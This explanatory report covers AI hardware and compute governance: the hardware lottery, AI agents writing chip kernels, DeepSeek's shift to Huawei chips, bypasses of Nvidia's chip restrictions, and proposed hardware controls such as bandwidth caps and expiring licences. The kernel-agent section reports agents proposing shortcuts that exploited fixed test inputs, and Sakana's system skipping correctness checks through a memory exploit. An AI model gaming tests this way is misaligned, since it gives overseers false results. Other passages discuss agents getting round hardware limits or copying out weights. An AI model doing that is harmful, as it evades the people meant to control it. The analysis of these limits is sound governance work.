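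Researchers can also change a method to suit the chips. For 10,000 tokens, a transformer's attention step compares tokens with one another and produces a table of up to 100 million scores. Early software wrote this table to the accelerator's main memory and read it back, which was slow. FlashAttention, published in 2022, works through the table in small blocks that fit in fast on-chip memory, and gets the same answer while moving much less data. Reorganising a calculation may therefore remove a slowdown that seems to come from the hardware. But researchers had a strong reason to do this work for attention, because transformers were already popular.

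### Could AI move back to ordinary processors?

If accelerators came to dominate AI partly by luck, a better method might move AI back to CPUs. Controls on AI chips would then miss models that train well on CPUs. Supercomputers full of CPUs already exist, and the second-hand market for CPUs is much larger than the one for AI chips.

The case for a comeback starts from wasted work. For any given input, ReLU sets many of a network's units to zero, but a chip that multiplies whole matrices computes them all anyway. In 2019, Chen and colleagues presented SLIDE, a training program that tries to find the active units first:

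1. It labels each unit according to its weights, using a hash function that tends to give similar lists of numbers the same label. (SHA-256, by contrast, gives similar inputs unrelated outputs.)
2. It applies the same function to the input.
3. It looks up the units with matching labels, which are the ones likely to respond strongly.
4. It computes and updates only those units.

These scattered look-ups suit a CPU better than a GPU. On a task with about 670,000 possible labels, SLIDE trained a network on a 44-core CPU 3.5 times faster than standard methods did on an Nvidia V100 GPU. Later work with Intel increased this speedup to as much as seven times.

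SLIDE is probably the best-measured example of a method that suits the less favoured chip, but the task suited it unusually well. With 670,000 labels to choose from, most of a network's computation is in its last layer, and only a few labels matter for each example. Other networks have less computation to skip. The CPU system was also no cheaper than the GPU system.

The comeback has not happened so far. ThirdAI, a company that grew out of this research, announced that it had trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on CPUs. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes further training of a model a thousand times larger, on 1,000 Huawei accelerators.

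Skipping unnecessary work did become common, but in a form that suits accelerators. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which a small network selects a few large blocks of weights for each token and the chip skips the rest. DeepSeek's R1, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. Each selected block still requires ordinary matrix multiplication.

### AI systems that write the missing code

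Much of the difficulty of using an unusual chip comes from software. Each operation needs a low-level program called a kernel, which controls the calculation and the movement of data into fast memory. A poorly written kernel can leave most of the chip idle. Programmers have written many more kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, than for its rivals.

Language models initially had the same bias. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) explains that they can learn from plenty of public CUDA code but very little code for Huawei's Ascend chips. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, cites a test in which GPT-5.2, given four attempts at each task, wrote correct kernels for 92% of tasks in CUDA but only 14% in Ascend's language.

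Feedback from the chip makes a large difference. In *MaxKernel*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 tasks from the benchmark JAXBench, using a TPU v6e. Without feedback, the model solved only 10 tasks with 100 attempts at each. In the full system, agents planned a kernel, compiled it, tested it, tuned its settings, measured where the time went, and tried again. With five parallel runs per task, this system solved all 50.

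The resulting kernels were on average 1.62 times as fast as code from Google's standard compiler. This average treats kernels slower than the compiler's code as equal to it in speed. Of the 50 kernels, 34 were faster. On eight production kernels, the agents' versions ran 2.32 times as fast as the reference code, compared with 2.02 times for versions written by people.

The system also wrote kernels for Gated DeltaNet, a component that replaces standard attention with a running summary of fixed size. AI-written code can therefore make it easier to try alternatives to the standard transformer, as well as to run existing models on new chips.

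Chun tested agents on a less familiar chip, FuriosaAI's RNGD, which had a new, sparsely documented programming language. Over 12 days in September 2026, agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra summarised the manual, measured the chip with small experiments, and collected 141 rules about what would work. They then optimised three kernels from Google's Gemma 4 model. The final versions were 3.75, 11.17 and 19.16 times as fast as the official starting code. They placed 7th of 79 teams on a competition's public leaderboard. Each kernel took at most 25% longer than the chip needed just to move the weights.

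The starting code was far from optimal, which explains much of the speedup, and the experiment covered only one chip and one run. Still, a 19-fold speedup with no change to the hardware is a reason to be careful about blaming a chip when a new type of model runs slowly on it.

The agents also proposed shortcuts that relied on the competition's fixed test inputs. Chun accepted these at first, then banned them as cheating and excluded them from the results. Similarly, Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, an earlier system from 2025, found a memory exploit that let some kernels skip the correctness checks. Speedups from AI-written code therefore need independent tests with varied inputs.

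AI systems have also improved at writing code for Ascend. The table combines results from earlier work, as reported in *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *CANNBot-CAKE*.

| System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoKernel | Correct kernels | 11% | 83% |
| AscendKernelGen | Medium-difficulty kernels that compile within ten attempts | 0% | 95.5% |
| AgenticCANN | Simple kernels that the system can write | 57% | 86% |
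| AscendOptimizer | Average speed of 127 operations | 1 | 1.19 |

The systems used different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable. The results suggest that getting a working kernel is becoming easy, while making an existing one much faster is harder. *AscendGYM* (2026), another benchmark for Ascend, also counts the tokens an agent uses, since a small speedup may not be worth a large bill.

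### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had a strong reason to change platforms. Shan and Patel (2026) explain in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek could not buy the computing power it needed, while Huawei had chips but no leading AI lab to demonstrate their value.

The move to Ascend chips happened in stages. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, 2025) reports that Huawei's cloud service was already running DeepSeek models on a system of 384 Ascend chips. In September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six programming tools, five of them its own. In December, it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Ascend 950 chips.

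TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, half of the replies started within 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens per second. Caching explains much of the quick start. According to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, the system could reuse earlier results for 97.2% of the input, leaving fewer than 3,000 new tokens to process in an average request.

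Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reports that developers had tuned most inference software for CUDA, so adapting it to Ascend chips was slow and brought little early benefit. An expert interviewed by 科技日报 said that simply porting the code would not have used the chips fully. DeepSeek had to adapt its calculations, its use of memory and the communication between chips.

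Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chip makers were struggling with training despite their success with inference. The Huawei-led team that James describes did only post-training, which refines a model after the main stage of training. A harder test of Huawei's chips may come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model mainly on the Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

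DeepSeek's move is good evidence that a determined company can leave Nvidia's platform, at least for inference, but weak evidence that it can abandon the mainstream approach to AI research. An Ascend 950 has separate cores for matrices and for other arithmetic, and it runs the same kind of model as Nvidia's chips. Even with a strong reason to look for alternatives, DeepSeek chose another accelerator rather than CPUs or a new type of AI.

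### Could a government steer AI through chip design?

A government that wanted researchers to develop a type of AI that was easier to inspect could pay for chips that ran it cheaply. The history of neural networks suggests that this could influence what researchers develop over a decade or two, but it would be a mistake to rely on it to prevent dangerous AI.

Specialised chips run certain patterns of arithmetic more efficiently, whatever the purpose. The matrix multiplications that translate a document can also help to find a security hole. A chip could discourage a dangerous use only if that use needed different arithmetic from harmless ones, and today's agents use the same models for both.

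Timing is also a problem. Yazdanbakhsh notes that chips can take two to three years to develop, while AI methods often change within weeks or months. By the time the new chips were ready, researchers might have adapted the method the government wanted to discourage so that it ran well on them. The government would also have to predict unintended uses, and few designers of gaming GPUs could have predicted how researchers would use them.

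Easier porting weakens the policy further by removing the slowdown caused by missing software. Suppose a discouraged type of model runs 20 times slower than its rival, and better kernels could make it ten times faster. It would then be only two times slower, which many developers would accept.

Better kernels cannot fix slowness caused by a chip's circuits. In the capsule network example, no kernel can exceed a sixty-fourth of the chip's peak speed unless someone finds a way to do the calculation with larger matrices. A policy based on the circuits would therefore last longer than one based on scarce software. But it would need almost every chip maker to cooperate, because developers could otherwise switch to a rival's chips, as DeepSeek did.

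Hooker and Yazdanbakhsh want to weaken the hardware lottery rather than use it. They recommend making it cheaper to explore new combinations of hardware and methods, and Yazdanbakhsh would accept somewhat less efficient chips to make them more flexible. A government could follow this advice by subsidising chips and software for a neglected approach that looks safer. That could give the approach a fair trial, but developers would still be free to build transformers on the accelerators they already own.

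## Have restrictions that manufacturers put on their own chips held?

Nvidia has several times sold chips it deliberately weakened, either to deter certain buyers or to comply with US export rules. Users eventually defeated a restriction that relied on software, and bypassed half of another that slowed down one instruction. There is no public report of anyone restoring memory or chip-to-chip links that Nvidia left out, but DeepSeek trained a leading model on chips with reduced links.

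### A limiter that recognised mining

In early 2021, gamers had trouble buying graphics cards, partly because people were using them to mine Ethereum. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) describes the mining calculation. Each attempt at a hash reads 64 times from a table of about 4 gigabytes, and each result determines where to read next. Mining speed therefore depends mainly on how quickly the card can fetch data from unpredictable places in its memory.

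Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card (the software that controls the card) would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, while games and other programs would run normally. In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made cards of three other models under the name Lite Hash Rate. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070*, had not seen the limiter slow anything except mining.

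Nvidia had promoted the limiter as "unhackable", according to TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*. The card accepted only drivers with Nvidia's digital signature, so miners could not delete the limiter from the driver and install the altered version. But less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia itself published a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted this driver because its signature was genuine. Nvidia withdrew it but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. The damage was limited because the driver worked only on Windows, while most large mining operations used Linux.

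| Date | What happened | Ethereum mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The RTX 3060 went on sale with the limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia published a driver without the full limiter | Up to 100% on some RTX 3060s |
| May 2021 | Nvidia added the limiter to more models and required newer drivers | About 50% |
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner partly bypassed the limiter | About 70% |
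| May 2022 | NiceHash, a mining software company, bypassed it completely | About 100% on most cards |

PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that NiceHash's software raised an RTX 3080 Ti's mining speed from 85–88 million to 117 million hashes per second. Before that, miners could use a card's full capacity only by mining a second cryptocurrency at the same time. Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* reports that the software still did not unlock two models with a newer version of the limiter.

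The limiter lasted long enough to matter. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, sixteen months after Nvidia extended the limiter to more models. For about twelve of those months, most of these cards mined Ethereum at half to 70% of their full speed. Miners also had the most to gain in the early months. The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) reports that their revenue reached a record in April 2021, and Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day in profit. By the time NiceHash released its bypass, most cards would have needed nearly a year to pay for themselves, and Ethereum was about to end mining.

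It is less clear that the limiter got more cards to gamers, since none of these reports measured its effect on sales. Smith thought Nvidia also wanted to sell miners its more expensive mining cards and to avoid a flood of second-hand gaming cards when the boom ended. Nvidia sold about $550 million of mining products in its 2022 financial year, according to figures Xing collected, but some miners would probably have bought these without the limiter.

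### A mining card with slow arithmetic

The CMP 170HX was one of those mining cards. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*, it launched in September 2021 and uses the GA100 chip with some of its arithmetic units disabled. The A100, then Nvidia's main GPU for AI, uses the same chip. The mining card cost roughly $4,000 to $5,000, and Nvidia had good reason not to let it compete with the A100.

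Xing estimated that the card's hardware should reach 12.6 trillion calculations per second (teraflops) on ordinary 32-bit numbers. In tests it reached only 0.39 trillion, about 1/32 of the estimate and barely more than an Nvidia card from 2007.

The cause was one slow instruction, the fused multiply-add, which computes *a* × *b* + *c* in a single step. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of such steps, so software normally uses this instruction wherever it can. But the card could still multiply and add separately at normal speed. When Xing compiled the test programs to do that, the card reached 6.2 teraflops, sixteen times its earlier speed. This was about half of its potential, as expected when two instructions replace one.

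Xing credits the idea to a blog post from October 2023, two years after the card's launch. Few people had a reason to look for it sooner. By Xing's rough estimate, Nvidia probably sold only 12,000 to 37,000 of these cards, and their owners could make money from mining until September 2022. After that, the cards were nearly worthless for mining, and Xing hoped they could ease the shortage of AI chips in places such as mainland China. An independent researcher could test the method on one card attached to a mini-PC.

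Other limits remained:

- **64-bit arithmetic**, which many scientific programs need, stayed at a few per cent of its potential or less. Avoiding the slow instruction made it even slower.
- **16-bit arithmetic** ran near its full speed of about 50 teraflops in some tests, but only at about 6.3 in PyTorch, the most common software library for AI.
- **Memory** was 8 gigabytes, compared with 40 or 80 on an A100.
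- **The connection to the host** could carry only about a gigabyte per second, roughly a thirtieth of what an A100's can. Xing thought that a hardware modification might widen it but did not test one.

At one byte per weight, the card's 8 gigabytes can hold a model with a little under 8 billion weights. Training with Adam needs about twenty times as much memory per weight, so the card could train a model with at most about 400 million weights unless the software moved data in and out of the card's memory.

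Xing also ran a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The card generated text at 39–78% of the speed that Xing estimated for an unrestricted card, and avoiding the slow instruction raised the low end of that range to 50%. Reading prompts takes more arithmetic, and the card did this at only 14–45% of the estimated speed, even when it avoided the slow instruction.

Text generation was affected less because it depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Nvidia had left the card's bandwidth almost as high as the A100's, since a mining card with slow memory would have been useless. A manufacturer that restricts a chip has to preserve whatever the permitted use needs, and here text generation, an unintended use, needed the same bandwidth as mining.

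### AI chips weakened for export

In 2022, the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 GPUs to China. Nvidia then offered the H800, which has the same memory and peak speed on AI arithmetic as the H100 but slower links to other GPUs in the same server. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia cut the bandwidth of these links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The paper is DeepSeek's own account of how it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

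V3 has the same mixture-of-experts design as R1. In most layers, each token uses 8 of 256 blocks of weights, called experts, which are spread over different GPUs, so the chips have to exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek adapted its hardware, software and model to the slower links:

1. It gave every server eight fast network cards, one for each GPU, to make up for some of the lost bandwidth.
2. It avoided splitting individual matrices among GPUs during training, because the GPUs would have had to combine their partial results constantly.
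3. It scheduled the work so that GPUs calculated on one batch of data while sending another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this could hide the communication time completely.
4. It limited the model's choice of experts. Each group of 32 experts shared a server, and the experts for any one token could be on at most four servers. A token's data crossed the slower network between servers once for each server, and the faster links inside the server then passed it on.

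The fourth change cut the worst-case traffic between servers from eight transfers per token to four. It also meant the model could not always use the experts it would otherwise have selected.

These measures also diverted up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processing blocks from calculation to communication, and made the software more complicated. Zhao and colleagues did not train the same model on H100s, so their paper cannot show how much total training time the slower links added. But the restriction did not prevent the training. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the total as 2.788 million GPU hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips.

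The number of chips was probably a more serious limit than the slow links between them, which DeepSeek could cope with by reorganising its software. DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand, a shortfall of about 14,000 that software could not make up.

DeepSeek has since made its models less dependent on fast links. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that divides the experts into small groups, so that the chip can calculate with one group while it receives data for the next. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, compared with software that did not calculate and transfer data at the same time. Together with other changes, it also let DeepSeek remove the limit on how many servers a token could use.

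The same paper gives a rule for how fast the links need to be. For the larger V4 model, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough to hide the communication for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H800 running at peak speed would need about 320 gigabytes per second, more than the 200 its links carry in each direction. Chips usually run well below their peak, which narrows the gap. Slower links therefore have little effect on a developer until they fall below such a threshold.

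### A slower chip with better memory

In October 2023, the United States banned sales of the H800 to China as well. Nvidia's next export chip, the H20, had much less computing power but better memory. The specifications in the table come from Liu (2026), *Think Before You Grid-Search*.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
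| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's computing power, but it can generate text faster for a single user. The 70-billion-weight model from the bug-fixing example can generate at most about 48 tokens per second on an H100 and 57 on an H20.

The H20 is slower than the H100 at reading long prompts. At peak speed, processing 100,000 tokens with that model would take an H100 about 7 seconds and an H20 about 47, not counting the attention step. With caching like DeepSeek's, which leaves only about 3,000 new tokens to process in an average request, an H20 would need about 1.4 seconds. The H20 would therefore hardly limit an agent that only runs a model, but training a model would take almost seven times as many H20s as H100s.

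DeepSeek's papers on V3 and V4 do not describe adapting to the H20, but Liu analyses how to serve a large DeepSeek-style model on 16 of them. Liu calculates that one way of dividing the model among the chips allows about 70 requests at once, while another allows about 644 but takes 2.4 times as long per token for a single user. These figures are mostly theoretical limits rather than measurements, but they suggest that how the software is arranged can matter as much as the chip.

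Chinese companies may not be able to rely on weakened chips for much longer. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia said in November 2026 it was no longer shipping H100-generation chips to China, even those with a US licence. DeepSeek's chief executive has told investors that training on more Chinese chips is a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

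### Which restrictions failed, and how fast?

The table compares what users got back in each case.

| Restriction | What users recovered | How long it took | Who had the motive and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recognises and slows one use (Lite Hash Rate) | 70% of full speed, then nearly all of it on most cards | About 3 and 12 months after the May 2021 extension | Developers of mining software |
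| One instruction is slow, but others can replace it (CMP 170HX) | About half of the 32-bit speed | About 2 years | A blogger and an independent researcher |
| Memory, links or computing power are missing (CMP 170HX, H800, H20) | None, but DeepSeek needed less link bandwidth | DeepSeek had trained V3 by December 2024 | A leading AI company |

The limiter was vulnerable because the cards still had all the hardware needed to mine at full speed. One team of programmers could find a way around it, and every miner could then download the result. Missing memory is harder to work around because each owner would have to modify their own card. Bitcoin ASICs are the extreme case, since they have no matrix-multiplication circuits to unlock.

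Ethereum mining was also unusually easy for Nvidia to recognise, because Ethereum's rules fixed the calculation and a miner who changed it would get worthless hashes. AI developers can change their calculations freely, for instance by training with forward passes alone. A limiter for AI training would therefore probably be harder to design than Lite Hash Rate, and AI companies would have more money than miners had to spend on defeating it.

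Missing hardware is a stronger restriction on the chip, but it does not necessarily achieve the restriction's purpose. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s without restoring the chips' full link speed. To stop a determined developer, a manufacturer would have to remove something the developer cannot replace with better software or more chips.

Three cases are not enough to estimate how often such restrictions fail. All three involve Nvidia, which had commercial reasons to keep its chips useful for other work and may have accepted weaker protection than a government would want for dangerous uses. Journalists are also more likely to report a bypass than a restriction that works. The cases do show that software restrictions on a programmable chip can fail within months when people can make money by removing them.

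The people who got around these restrictions owned the cards and could install any software they liked. An agent on someone else's hardware may not have permission to replace the driver that the limiter depended on. But an agent doesn't need that permission to avoid the CMP 170HX's slow instruction if it can compile its own programs for the card. Finding that workaround would probably take less than two years now, since the agents that Chun tested learned how an unfamiliar chip behaved within 12 days.

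## Which hardware limits have been proposed for governing AI, and what would each one limit?

Researchers and governments have also proposed hardware limits for safety. Most of these would leave the chip as general-purpose as before but restrict who may use it, for how long, with which programs, or with how many other chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose. Seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify what chip owners report, and seven enforce rules. The paper also rates each mechanism as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development, or speculative. Export controls, inspections and closing a cloud customer's account are deployable now. Nearly all the mechanisms that need new circuits on the chip would first require at least one research programme.

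### Why supporters start with chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that rival states could not rely on goodwill alone to keep an agreement on AI, because each might gain by cheating. Chips suit such an agreement because inspectors can count them and check that they haven't been moved. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules about them would affect few other chip users.

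Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so each of the proposed limits could stop a dangerous model this year but fail to stop an equally capable one in three years. Hooker, who described the hardware lottery, calls fixed thresholds on training computation "shortsighted and likely to fail", according to Ansari. A regulator can lower a threshold over time, but each reduction affects more harmless users.

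### Thresholds on chip performance

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export chips above a certain performance level to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the aim as restricting China's ability to obtain technology to modernise its military.

The first version of the rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both speed and the bandwidth of their links to other chips, so Nvidia could still sell the H800, which had slower links. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link test and added a test of performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance divided by its area. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine.

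According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip falls into the lower of two controlled tiers if it has a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368, a little over 1% below the first test's threshold. If it is the same size as an H100, its density is about 2.9, which is below the second test's threshold. Neither test counted memory bandwidth, so the H20 could keep its fast memory.

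BIS's newer *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) does count memory bandwidth. It lets exporters apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China if the chips score under 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments to China cannot exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers. In November 2026, the rule on remote access also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which Morrison Foerster attributes to concern about diversion.

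These thresholds limit a Chinese company's access to fast chips. The weaker chips it can still buy are slower, but they aren't limited to certain kinds of computation, since a chip that scores 2,368 can do every computation that one scoring 15,800 can.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues against relying on such thresholds because smuggling is reportedly widespread, developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, and the benefits of AI depend on how widely people use it as well as on who trains the largest model. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite the export controls.

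DeepSeek is a mixed example, because the controls also kept its cluster small. Chatham House accepts that the controls appear to limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. It would supplement them with thresholds on training, restrictions on who can run which queries on a model and at what scale, and checks on cloud customers, because getting around all of these at once is harder.

### Slow links between groups of chips

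Scher and Thiergart's most detailed proposal is to let chips communicate quickly within a small group, called a pod, but very slowly with anything outside it. This would limit training more than inference, because training has to move far more data between pods.

In the usual method, pods have to combine their gradients after every batch, and there is one gradient for every weight. A pod that only runs the model takes in and sends out tokens, which are tiny by comparison. Scher and Thiergart work through an example with pods of 128 H100s and Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights:

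1. At two bytes each, one set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. A batch takes 6.2 seconds, so a training pod has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second.
2. A pod running the model can read about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.
3. Cleverer training methods might compress the gradients a hundredfold and exchange them a hundred times less often. Training would then need only 13.1 megabytes per second.
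4. A cap of 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 megabit, is still enough for inference but slows this improved training about a hundredfold.

Inspectors could check the cap by looking at cables and network equipment, without seeing anyone's code. A metal cage around each pod would block signals from hidden radio transmitters. Loading Llama through the capped link would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally opens a fast connection, for instance once every 48 hours. A developer could try to exchange gradients during these openings, but about 28,000 batches would pass between exchanges, and the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite went no further than 500.

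Training over slow links has improved quickly since that calculation. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (March 2026) reported training a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes. It then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the weights, each rounded to two bits, and saved the rest to add to the next round. This cut the amount of data sent by a factor of more than 146. Each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time computing.

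*Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes a run with weaker hardware in which each participant held only one part of the model. The table compares these runs with an earlier one, INTELLECT-1.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Participants | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 at once, with 8 H100s each | Internet |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 contributing at once, with at least 8 B200s each | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up |
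| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 over 40 days, mostly with consumer GPUs | Internet |

These models are still far from the frontier. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's rules for large models. It is still unclear, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) said, how far these methods can keep up with the largest data centres.

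The proposed cap would still slow training. If Covenant-72B's exchanges slowed in proportion to the links, they would take between two and ten hours at 1 megabit per second instead of 70 seconds, and training would take about 7 to 29 times as long. A pod of 128 H100s would slow down even more, because it would finish each round of computing sooner and then wait for the exchange. A looser cap would do little to slow training. Ansari describes an idea from a BIS request for comments that would have allowed almost 1 gigabyte per second outside a pod, 16 times the download speed in the Covenant-72B measurements. Methods for training over slow links are also still improving. *SPICE* (2026), published in November, reports that when links are slow, exchanging fewer numbers with more partners trains a better model than exchanging more numbers with fewer partners.

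A bigger problem is that a cap limits only the chips inspectors know about. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who spreads a training run over many small, unregistered sites. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s and an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection.

| Size of training run | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
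| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 34 | $31 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

With these connections, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs about three times as much as it would in one data centre. The larger runs also produce worse models than their size suggests, because a model has to fit into the memory of one or two small sites. Rahman estimates that the largest run would produce a model no better than one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These figures extrapolate far beyond any real run, though Rahman says the assumptions are mostly pessimistic for the developer. They are a strong argument against exempting small sites. Rahman therefore recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, tracing payments, and registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

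Evolution strategies are unproven for frontier models, but they could work even over a link of 1 megabit per second, which would carry the 4 megabytes of scores for one update in about half a minute. A regulator who set the bandwidth cap by the size of gradients would be relying on developers to keep training with gradients.

Ansari rates limits on outside network equipment as near-term and limits built into chips as speculative. Either would slow large training runs but hardly affect an agent running inside a pod. Either would also slow an agent or a thief trying to copy the model's weights to another machine. Copying Llama 3.1 405B out would take 75 days, as long as copying it in, or less than five days if it could be compressed to one bit per weight.

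### Lists of approved programs

Some parts needed for an allow-list, which lets a chip run only approved programs, already exist. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at manufacture, checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and can send signed reports about its state to another computer. It can also run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. Scher and Thiergart suggest using such environments to run only code that two countries have both approved, without showing either country the other's secrets.

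This would limit the kinds of computation a chip may do by requiring permission for them. The chip would still have the circuits for a forbidden computation, so it could do it if somebody approved it or broke the check.

Attackers could realistically break the check. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly found ways into SGX, Intel's version of a trusted execution environment, and that the designers of such systems generally do not try to stop sophisticated physical attacks. In the sources Ansari reviewed, trusted execution environments on GPUs did not yet cover workloads spread over several GPUs. Ansari therefore concludes that the technique needs research and development before governments could depend on it.

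Even if nobody breaks the list, it may permit too much, because an approved program can itself be general. If the list includes a Python interpreter, it effectively includes every Python program that fits in memory. An approved language model will accept any prompt. Li and Ding's training method runs through an ordinary inference engine, so it would also get past a list that named only the engine. To prevent fine-tuning, the list would have to specify every weight, including those in adapters. A strict list could therefore be good at stopping training on the chip, but it could restrict an agent to harmless tasks only if the approved model was itself limited to those tasks.

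### Licences that expire

With an operating licence, the chip works normally until its permission runs out. The most detailed design that Ansari describes, by Petrie, puts thousands of small security blocks all over the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. A block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number.
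3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Computing uses up the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its piece of circuitry and the chip no longer works properly.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. This design removes access to a working chip. Another version, from the research organisation RAND, limits speed instead, reducing a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its normal performance.

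A licence has an advantage over Nvidia's mining limiter because it does not have to detect what the chip is doing. It also limits the damage from mistakes like Nvidia's accidental driver release, because a licence issued in error would expire.

The main objection is political, because whoever signs the licences could switch off another country's AI industry, and few governments would accept that from the United States or anyone else. Supporters answer that a licence could require signatures from several governments. This would make abuse harder, but it would also let a few governments block a renewal by refusing to sign. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

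Owners could also attack the chips physically, for instance by disturbing the voltage while a block checks a signature. Ansari expects well-funded groups to succeed on some chips but considers it implausible that even a state would edit thousands of chips one by one. A back door inserted at the factory would be more serious because every chip in the production run would have it. Ansari says the off-switch needs research and development.

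### A second processor that supervises the first

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more adaptable system called FlexHEG. A secure processor would sit between an accelerator and everything else, where it could inspect all data and instructions going in and out. An interlock would stop the accelerator from executing any instruction the processor had not permitted. Both would be inside a sealed enclosure lined with sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh. If someone cut the mesh, the device would wipe its secret keys and blow tiny fuses throughout the accelerator, ruining it.

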